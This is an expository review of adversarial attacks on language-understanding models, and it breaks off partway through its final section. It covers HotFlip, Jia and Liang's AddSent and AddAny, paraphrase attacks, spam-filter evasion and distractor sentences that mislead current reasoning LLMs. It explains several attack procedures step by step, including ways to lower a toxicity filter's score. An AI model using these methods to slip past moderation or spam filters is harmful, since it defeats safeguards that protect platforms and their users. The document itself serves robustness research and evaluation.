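# Realistic and unrealistic attacks on language-understanding models: sentence-level black-box attacks and HotFlip

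## What a text attack is and what would make it realistic

A natural language understanding (NLU) model is a program that classifies text, answers questions about it or judges what follows from it. Examples include spam filters and systems that score online comments for toxicity. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model under attack, called the target model, makes a mistake that a human reader would not. Researchers build adversarial examples partly to find security holes and partly to see what a model has actually learned in training, and they disagree about which attacks are realistic.

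The disagreement is usually over which of two kinds of attack is more realistic. Sentence-level attacks add a sentence to a text or paraphrase a whole one. Most need no access to the model's internals, but critics often objected that no real attacker would change a text that way. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead changes a handful of characters, chosen by calculation from the model's parameters. HotFlip is only partly realistic, though it is usually described as the realistic one. It limits what may change in a text, but it needs full access to the model, which most real attackers don't have.

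### From pictures to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in their work on image recognition, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried. In one set, the altered pictures look just like the originals, but the network labelled them all as ostriches. Random noise did far less damage. A network correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits that had so much random noise a person could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial versions, which looked much cleaner. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered images, an effect known as transfer.

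Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a change too small to see can alter a network's output because many small shifts add up. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and each input shifts by *ε* in whichever direction raises the sum, then the sum grows by *εmn*. An image has so many pixels that this total can be large even when no single pixel moves by more than *ε*. In their best-known demonstration, *ε* was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network classified a panda as a gibbon, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*.

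*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) lists three differences between attacking text and attacking images. First, text is discrete, so while a pixel can get 0.7% brighter, no letter lies 0.7% of the way from "d" to "e". Second, readers can see the edits, and spell-checkers often catch them. Third, an edit can change what the text means. Deleting a "not" from a film review can reverse its verdict, whereas changing a single pixel doesn't turn a cat into another animal.

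Whether a change preserves meaning affects whether it counts as an attack at all. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in the sentence "this was a good movie". A sentiment classifier that then switches from positive to negative has classified the new sentence correctly. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the model err, and that figure means little unless the correct answer stays the same. Text attacks therefore come with constraints, which are rules on what an attack may change. They typically concern meaning, grammar, how much of the original text remains and how suspicious the result looks.

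### Levels of edit

A character-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes single characters. The basic edit used by Ebrahimi and colleagues is a flip, which replaces one character or word with another. In one example, their classifier labeled a news item about the Soweto township marking its centenary "in a mood of optimism" as World with 57% confidence. After they changed "mood" to "mooP", it labeled the item as Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

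Word-level attacks do the same with whole words. One of the HotFlip examples is a negative review that calls "enigma" a good name for a film so "obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" leaves the review just as negative, but causes the sentiment classifier to misclassify it.

The standard example of a sentence-level attack comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). A question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the accompanying paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model then answered Jeff Dean.

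A small edit can be easier to detect than an added sentence. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, point out that a spell-checker easily detects character-level attacks, while an attacker can insert a grammatical sentence anywhere in the input. Any word processor would underline the typo "MooP" but nothing in the Jeff Dean sentence, though a football fan would not recognize the "Champ Bowl" it mentions.

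### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients (explained below). With score-based black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the probabilities that the model returns. With decision-based black-box access, the attacker can send inputs but sees only the final label or answer. This division follows *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a paper about images in which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued that neither gradients nor scores are available in most real-world settings.

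Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, extended the argument to text. They list HotFlip among the attacks whose requirements are "not realistic", and they also call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can read confidence scores. Their own attack uses only the model's predicted labels. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words or finds closer synonyms as long as the label stays wrong.

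They are mostly right about gradients. Companies usually keep their models' parameters private, as Xu and colleagues note, although an attacker can compute gradients for a model with published weights. Their claim about scores is too broad. Google's Perspective service returns a toxicity score that an attacker can use, and Goyal and colleagues describe an attack that lowered it by adding full stops and extra spaces.

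Some attackers can't even see the label the model predicts. *Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes that the attacker can't query the target model at all and gets a single attempt. That is roughly the position of someone posting one comment to a site whose moderation system they have never tested.

### Loss, gradient and one-hot vector

White-box attacks rest on three pieces of machinery that anyone who trains a neural network also uses.

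The loss measures how wrong the model's output is compared with the correct answer. For a classifier, it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In the Soweto example, the model gave the correct label, World, a probability of 57%, so the loss was −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. After the flip, the model gave Science and Technology 95%, which left at most 5% for World and raised the loss to at least about 3.0. An attacker raises the loss by changing only the input, whereas training lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters.

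The gradient tells the attacker which way to push. It is a list with one entry for each number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. A positive entry means "increase this", a negative one "decrease this". A computer can work out the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, but only if it has the parameters. For images the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues is then a single line:

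η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the parameters, *x* the picture and *y* its correct label. ∇ₓ*J* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and *η* is the change to add, which raises or lowers each pixel by *ε* depending on the sign of that pixel's entry in the gradient.

Text must be converted into numbers before a model can process it. One way to represent a character is a one-hot vector, which has one slot for each character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot for the character present and a 0 everywhere else. In an alphabet of only a, b, c and d, the letter "d" is (0, 0, 0, 1). A word-level model can do the same with one slot per word in its vocabulary. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changes the "d" slot in the fourth letter's vector from 1 to 0 and the "P" slot from 0 to 1.

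The gradient has an entry for every slot, including the slots of letters that don't appear in the text. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate of how each possible replacement would change the loss, and HotFlip uses these estimates to choose its flips. The estimates are approximate because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while replacing "d" with "P" is a discrete jump.

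### Spam came first

Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first adversarial examples against deep neural networks for text, but people had already been attacking simpler text classifiers for profit for years. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got past filters by inserting words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game between a filter and an adversary who knows everything about the filter. The adversary loses something with each edit and stops when the loss exceeds the gain. For example, a spammer won't alter an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

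A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic". Their attacker instead sends messages to a test account behind the filter and observes which ones are blocked. This is now called decision-based access. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the attack typically disguised a spam email by changing between 10 and 34 words, and more than half the time it came within 17% of the smallest change possible. The median number of test messages it needed ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyze and thought that a practical attacker could manage with far fewer.

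Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested a much cruder attack, in which a spammer appends innocent-looking words to a message. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through when the words were chosen by comparing public collections of ordinary English and of spam. With test queries, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it.

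Daniel Lowd, who in 2005 objected to assuming that attackers have perfect knowledge, later co-wrote HotFlip, which requires it. The two positions are consistent because HotFlip was meant to study the worst case, which need not be likely. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that complete knowledge of a model can reveal much larger vulnerabilities than blind guessing does.

### Three questions about realism

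A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and what they can change. The spam papers state theirs explicitly. Much of the later disagreement over text attacks comes from vague threat models, which leave "realistic" with three possible meanings. An attack may be realistic in one sense but not in another.

A realistic attack requires only access that the attacker can get. Sentence-level attacks generally meet this standard. The simplest version of Jia and Liang's attack needs no contact with the model, and their main version needs only a few queries. A third version, which adds strings of gibberish, needs the model's probabilities and can take thousands of queries for one example. HotFlip in its original form needs the model's parameters, so it fails against any model whose owner keeps them private.

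An attack is more realistic if the edited text still serves the attacker's purpose. HotFlip's character flips mostly meet this condition. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort news items by topic, median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered items, so an advertisement with a few such flips would presumably still sell. Whether sentence-level attacks meet the condition depends on the purpose. Padding a spam email with harmless text barely hinders the spammer, but it is hard to say who would benefit from adding a false sentence about a quarterback. Jia and Liang had no such person in mind, as they were testing whether models understand what they read.

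It seems doubtful that a real attacker would bother with either method. Jia and Liang's main attack used about fifty handwritten grammar rules, then five crowd workers to repair each sentence and three more to vet the results. HotFlip takes little compute once the attacker has the model, but a spammer who can type "vi@gra" and see whether the message arrives has little reason to obtain the model.

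## Sentence-level attacks as tests of understanding

Jia and Liang wanted to know whether programs that scored well on a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), could actually read. SQuAD contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer to each question is a stretch of words in the paragraph. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 on the standard measure, close to the human score of 91.2.

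That measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for a partly correct answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the system returned). If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system returns "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, usually written as 67.

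Jia and Liang suspected that the systems got their scores by matching words. Other researchers had already argued that a system can answer many SQuAD questions by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, close to words from the question. This trick works as long as only one sentence in the paragraph resembles the question. Adding a second sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it might therefore expose a system that relies on the trick, which more test questions of the same sort would never do.

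### Overstability and oversensitivity

Adversarial images exploit what Jia and Liang call oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer even though nothing important in the input has changed. Their attack tests for the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model treats two inputs as equivalent even though their meanings differ. In their example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but describe different people moving in different years.

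Overstability was also easier to test than oversensitivity. Testing a text model for oversensitivity requires rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, which no program could do reliably in 2017. In a test for overstability, the attacker changes the meaning and only has to make sure the new sentence doesn't answer the question.

Jia and Liang set two conditions for a fair test. A person reading the altered paragraph must still give the original answer, and the altered example must stay close to the original. They then score a model *f* by its average F1 on the altered examples:

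Adv(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

Here *D* is the test set, *p* a paragraph, *q* a question, *a* its correct answer, *A* the procedure that alters the example, and *v* the F1 score of the model's answer. Ordinary accuracy is the same average without *A*. Since *A* may query the model before choosing an alteration, the result can be a worst case for that model.

### How AddSent writes a sentence

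The main attack, AddSent, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question so that the original answer no longer fits it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a dictionary database, and swaps names and numbers for the nearest word in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the paragraph as it was.
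2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each. Jeff Dean stands in for every person, and for the kind of proper noun in this example the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using the handwritten grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
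4. Crowd workers repair the grammar and throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. Up to five versions survive. AddSent tries each one on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because readers expect a topic sentence at the beginning, and in the middle it could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

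AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one of the approved versions at random instead of trying them on the target model. It relies only on the assumption that models in general are overstable.

AddAny doesn't require its output to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the F1 of each possible answer weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. The search needs these probabilities because changing one word seldom changes the model's top answer, so the top answer alone wouldn't show progress. AddAny goes through the ten positions up to six times, with four new random starts after the third pass, and stops as soon as the model's answer has no word in common with the correct one.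 The output is gibberish that repeats many words from the question. A variant called AddCommon does the same without the question's words.

### Scores for models and people

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four models, the single and combined ("ensemble") versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. The table gives average F1 scores. The model averages for AddOneSent were calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

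| | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | – | – |
| AddAny | 6.7 | – | – |

No model scored well under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble, which had the highest original score, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and even the most resistant model, Mnemonic Reader, scored only 46.6.

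The errors seem to come from word-matching. When an attack turned a correct answer from one of the four main models into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. To the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" the attack added "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". Models also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Presumably, a long exact match meant that the original sentence fit the question more closely than the added one did.

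People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but this overstates how often the added sentences fooled them. AddSent takes the worst result from as many as five versions of a paragraph, and Jia and Liang gave each version to a separate group of three workers. Any of these groups can make a mistake that has nothing to do with the added sentence. If each of five groups had an independent 7% chance of answering wrongly, at least one of the five would be wrong about 30% of the time, even on unaltered paragraphs. AddOneSent gives people only one chance to make a mistake, as the original paragraphs do. People lost 3.4 points on that test, while the sixteen models lost almost 29. When people answered the original correctly but went wrong under AddSent, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

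Jia and Liang also read 100 examples on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed under AddSent. In one, the added sentence could count as an answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, such as "the Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters". In another 100 examples, made with AddAny, the added words never contradicted the correct answer.

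AddSent examples transferred well between models. When Jia and Liang tested sentences chosen to fool one of the four main models on the other three, those models scored between 31.6 and 40.3, always lower than on AddOneSent's random choices. AddAny's gibberish was much more specific to its target. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on the strings made for it, while the single Match-LSTM model scored 58.4 on the same strings. So AddSent seems to have exploited a weakness these models shared, whereas much of AddAny's extra damage came from weaknesses specific to the targeted model.

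### Rewording a whole sentence

Within about a year, three groups took up the problem Jia and Liang had avoided, which was how to test a model for oversensitivity by automatically rewording a sentence and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had software developers in mind. They wanted to catch the mistakes that ordinary users would trigger just by phrasing things in their own way, before the developers released a model. Their program translates a sentence into French and Portuguese and back again, which produces many rewordings, and tries them on the model until its answer changes. It needs only decision-based access. To judge whether a rewording *x′* means the same as the original *x*, it uses the translation system's own probabilities:

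*S*(*x*, *x′*) = min(1, *P*(*x′*|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*))

The numerator is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x′*, and the denominator is the probability that it returns *x* unchanged. The score uses a ratio because a sentence with many good paraphrases splits its probability among them, so each has a low probability on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to choose the score below which a rewording no longer counted as equivalent.

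The program then looks for search-and-replace rules that produce such errors on many inputs. It discards rules that too often change the meaning, picks a small set that together cause as many errors as possible, and gives them to a person for approval. One rule adds a second question mark. A reading comprehension model answered 1,230 km to "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" to "How long is the Rhine??". This rule alone made 3% of the model's correct answers wrong.

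Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules of their own. On a model that answers questions about images, the experts' rules turned 3.0% of correct predictions into errors, while the program's rules, after the same experts had vetted them, did so for 14.2%. On a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 3.3% and 10.9%. For the image questions, the experts accepted fewer than nine of the program's 20 rules on average, and the rules they rejected included one that swapped "on" for "in".

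Rewordings by machine translation tend to keep the structure of the original sentence. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a system that changes the structure deliberately. They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to label more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, with one sentence in each pair machine-translated from Czech. They then trained a neural network to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second one's structure. A user supplies a sentence and a rough outline of the desired structure, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. With that outline, the system turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier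 that had judged the first version correctly got the second one wrong.

Iyyer and colleagues used ten outlines to generate paraphrases of each test sentence, and counted an example as broken if at least one paraphrase turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Their paraphrases broke 41.8% of the film-review sentences, while plain translation into Czech and back broke 20.2%. On a second task, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%.

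Some of these successes were probably not errors by the model. When Iyyer and colleagues showed 100 of the adversarial film-review sentences to crowd workers, the workers agreed with the original label for only 77.1% of them. Even when the original label still applies, the attack can make the wording worse. It changed a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" into one that began "so he 's filmed in a natural , unforced style".

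Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for new sentences without rewriting the old one directly. They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, so that nearby lists tend to give similar sentences. The set of all such lists is the generator's latent space. A second network, the inverter, goes the other way and finds the list that corresponds to a given sentence. The attack looks for the nearest list whose sentence changes the model's prediction:

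*z*\* = argmin ‖*z̃* − *I*(*x*)‖ subject to *f*(*G*(*z̃*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)

*I* is the inverter, *G* the generator, *f* the target model and *z̃* a candidate list. In practice, the program samples random lists in a small region around *I*(*x*), turns each into a sentence and runs the model on it, widening the region until a sentence changes the prediction. Like the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, it requires only the model's final label.

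Their main text experiments were on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in jean shorts grilling, and the second reads "The man is walking his dog." The simplest of three classifiers correctly labeled this a contradiction. After the attack changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the same classifier labeled it as following from the first.

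The main finding of Zhao and colleagues was that the search had to go farther to fool more accurate classifiers. The average distance to the nearest adversarial sentence was 0.12 for a classifier with 62.0% accuracy, 0.14 for one with 69.6%, and 0.26 for one with 89.0%. They proposed using this distance to compare models without labeled test data. They also tried the search on the October 2017 version of Google Translate and found sentences from which it dropped a verb. For example, its German translation of "A man walking down a street playing" meant "a man playing along a street."

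The search's weakness is that it requires a changed prediction but doesn't check that the correct answer has stayed the same. Against the most accurate classifier, it changed the sentence about walking the dog to "A man is winning a race", which is not a paraphrase. In a small trial with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the sentences made against the middle classifier to be similar to the original, but only 58% of those made against the most accurate one.

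### Distracting sentences and current models

The target models in those experiments are long obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use tests of this kind. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) traces a line of work on large language models from Shi and colleagues' 2023 study of irrelevant sentences in grade-school maths problems to systematic benchmarks such as GSM-DC in 2025.

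Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested AddSent itself on ELECTRA, a family of small language models from 2020, and counted only answers that exactly matched the correct one. The score fell from 85.5% to 68.9% for the larger version, which has 110 million parameters, and from 78.2% to 54.0% for the smaller one, which has 14 million. Both drops are smaller than those of all sixteen models tested in 2017, although exact match and F1 are slightly different measures.

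Current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are thousands of times larger. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for a kind of universal trigger, a sentence that would mislead these models when added to almost any maths problem. Since reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, they attacked a cheaper stand-in, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o proposed additions to each problem, and a third model judged whether V3's answer was wrong. Within 20 attempts per problem, they misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. Of those 574 altered problems, 114 also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

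Rajeev and colleagues checked the successful examples by hand and found that only 60% kept their original meaning. They also kept three sentences that don't depend on the problem: a remark about saving at least 20% of one's earnings, the statement "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 new problems, these sentences raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5% and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs to 8.0%, about 2.8 times its normal rate.

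The tripling is less impressive than it sounds, because it means roughly ten failed problems instead of three, and a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. A model that made random errors 1.5% of the time would err at least once on about 4.4% of problems if it tried each one three times independently. The same effect lowered people's scores on AddSent. Rajeev and colleagues calculated their baseline from ten runs per problem, which may or may not correct for this. The figures for single sentences are more reliable. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of error. The question about 175 isn't really irrelevant, since a reader could take it as a hint.

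The added sentences had a clearer effect on the length of the answers. R1's responses grew to more than 1.5 times their original length on 28% of problems, and those of OpenAI's o1 did on 26%. The model's operator pays for the extra text even when the final answer is right.

Longer distractions do far more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added whole passages to the problems in eleven existing benchmarks. The passages were random documents, random chat histories, or "hard negatives", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, since superseded, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat and 48.0 with a hard negative. As with AddSent, text that resembled the question lowered most models' scores the most. The effect depended heavily on the task. With hard negatives,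 Gemini's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents. Lee, Jo and colleagues also found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer.

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for a small model with 8 billion parameters and comes from a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. That model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while its ordinary average over the eleven benchmarks fell by about 45%. Lee and colleagues also filtered out passages that would have helped a model. Jia and Liang took a different precaution by checking that their passages didn't mislead people.

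An added sentence can have some effect even if it doesn't resemble the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examined what happens inside language models when a single irrelevant sentence of 8 to 18 words comes before a question. The sentence lowered the score that the model computed for the right answer, whether it was about mechanics, another country's geography, or the same country as the question. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used one fixed sentence for every question, but the damage was greater when they picked the worst sentence for each.

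A model can change its answer for reasons other than being misled by a distractor. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about the order of people in a line, built from statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". When they added statements about unrelated people, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Iyyer and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the examples a model answers correctly. That method would have counted all of the 14.8% as successful attacks and missed the 14.6%.

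Jiang and Zhai also tested rewording, by changing statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffling the order of the statements. This caused many inconsistent answers from models that used little or no reasoning. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles in their original form but solved both versions of only 56.8%. Reasoning removed nearly all of these errors. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.9% on the original puzzles and 99.4% on the reworded ones for lines of up to 1,024 people.

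At 2,048 people the gap reappeared, with scores of 94.0% on the original puzzles and 65.0% on the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed other things about how they presented these longest puzzles, so length may not be the only cause. The longest puzzles were no harder in principle, because every question was about the two people at the ends of the line, and one statement that mentions either of them is enough to answer it.

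## Why sentence-level attacks were called unrealistic, and the replies

Jia and Liang built AddSent to test whether models could read. Critics later judged it, together with the paraphrase attacks, as something a real attacker might do, and found it implausible. Most of this criticism is younger than HotFlip, so HotFlip can't have been an answer to it. Jia and Liang published in July 2017 and Ebrahimi and colleagues in December of the same year. The survey by Zhang and colleagues followed in 2019, and the bluntest version of the charge appeared three years after that, in a paper by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*

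Zhang and colleagues argue that visible edits would rarely get past a real system. The edits they name are flipped characters and changed words, so this criticism applies more to HotFlip than to AddSent. They object to Jia and Liang's attack because making attacks by hand is "time-consuming and impractical". They describe the added text as "manually-chosen meaningless paragraphs", which isn't quite right, since a program drafted a single sentence and people only corrected it. They also acknowledge that researchers who followed Jia and Liang were mostly examining how robust models are, and weren't proposing practical attacks.

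Chen and colleagues use "sentence-level" to mean paraphrase attacks such as that of Iyyer and colleagues. They dismiss these in two sentences, arguing that the attacks rely on a paraphrasing model and are therefore "unlikely to happen in reality". They use the same phrase for attacks that send hundreds of queries, but not for attacks that add sentences. Their list of tricks that real attackers use includes putting a distracting sentence at the end of a message, and they cite Jia and Liang's paper as one of the sources for that list.

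The two groups of critics also disagree about what would make an attack practical. Zhang and colleagues want edits that nobody can perceive. Chen and colleagues consider someone who wants to post abuse on a website. The post has to get past the filter and make sense to readers, but it doesn't matter if they notice the altered spelling. Which of them is right depends on whether someone who might object will read the text before it takes effect.

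### A rule needs a motivating example

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out the principle behind these complaints in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed papers on defending models against adversarial examples, mostly in image recognition, and found that well over fifty used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, as measured by a fixed formula. Many gave security as their motive, but few described an attacker who would have to follow these rules. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give the reader "at least one sufficiently motivating example". They then looked for examples themselves, sorting the rules by what the attacker may submit.

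| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a normal input | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
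| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Many attackers would benefit from being subtle, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find one who needed an undetectable change to succeed. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping, so whoever streams it doesn't need to hide the change.

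A realistic attack must also be one that an attacker would choose over easier ones. Papers on altered images often imagined an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Several published defences made this attack easier by raising the model's error rate on unaltered inputs.

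Unmotivated rules can also lead defenders to protect against the wrong thing. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best available defence against small changes to pictures of handwritten digits with large changes instead. They altered the background as much as they liked while leaving the digit legible, and the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries to find an error.

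AddSent fits the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, though they weren't writing about it. The attacker gets a paragraph and a question and must leave the correct answer intact, so AddSent makes a content-preserving change. It is hard to find an attacker who would accept that restriction. Someone who could edit the paragraph about John Elway could replace his name, which is the equivalent of knocking over the sign. Paraphrase attacks are easier to motivate, because a spammer can use any wording that still advertises the product. HotFlip needs a motivating example as much as AddSent does, since nothing limits a spammer to a few flips.

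### The crowd workers

AddSent is laborious because crowd workers have to correct and vet its sentences. When Jia and Liang wanted adversarial examples for a whole training set, they found this too expensive and used the program's uncorrected sentences instead.

Most of that labour, though, went into making the test fair, so that a wrong answer would count against the model. An attacker has no reason to be fair, so one handwritten sentence would be enough, and misleading human readers as well would only help. Language models can now also draft such sentences, as they did for Rajeev and colleagues and for Lee and colleagues.

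AddOneSent, which picks an approved sentence at random, still depends on the crowd workers but needs no access to the target model. However, Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model always draws on the same pool of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them.

The critics don't mention a more serious limitation, which is that AddSent and AddOneSent both build the added sentence from the question. An attacker would therefore have to know what someone was going to ask and roughly what kind of answer was correct. Common questions are easy enough to guess, but the attack works worst on short questions. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Jia and Liang explain that changing one word of a short question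 can make the added sentence irrelevant, whereas a long question leaves many other words to match. The attack is therefore strongest on long, specific questions, which an outsider would find hardest to predict.

### Queries, probabilities and gibberish

AddAny, which assembles a string of ten words by trial and error, is much harder to defend as a realistic threat. For a question of ten different words, it tries about 30 candidates at each position, so one pass through the string takes about 300 queries. A full search, with three passes on one string and three more on each of five strings, takes about 5,400 queries. Few outsiders could send that many. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload forbidden material.

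AddAny also needs the probability of every possible answer. Even some published research models didn't provide these probabilities, so Jia and Liang ran AddAny on only four of the sixteen models they tested. They didn't try it on people either, because the search would have required too many human answers.

Chen and colleagues, like Maheshwary and colleagues, assume that a real attacker sees only the model's decisions. But Moraffah and Liu (2024) argue in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* that deployed classifiers most commonly return probabilities, citing Microsoft Azure and MetaMind, two online services that classify text. Two services are weak evidence for what is most common, and a person posting to a social network usually sees only whether the post appears. The decisions-only assumption seems to hold for filters but not for classification services.

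Moraffah and Liu also show that a search guided by probabilities needn't end in gibberish. Their attack works in a loop:

1. One network, the encoder, turns the original sentence into a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, can turn such lists back into sentences.
2. The program adds random noise to the list many times over, which gives a batch of nearby lists, and decodes each one into a sentence.
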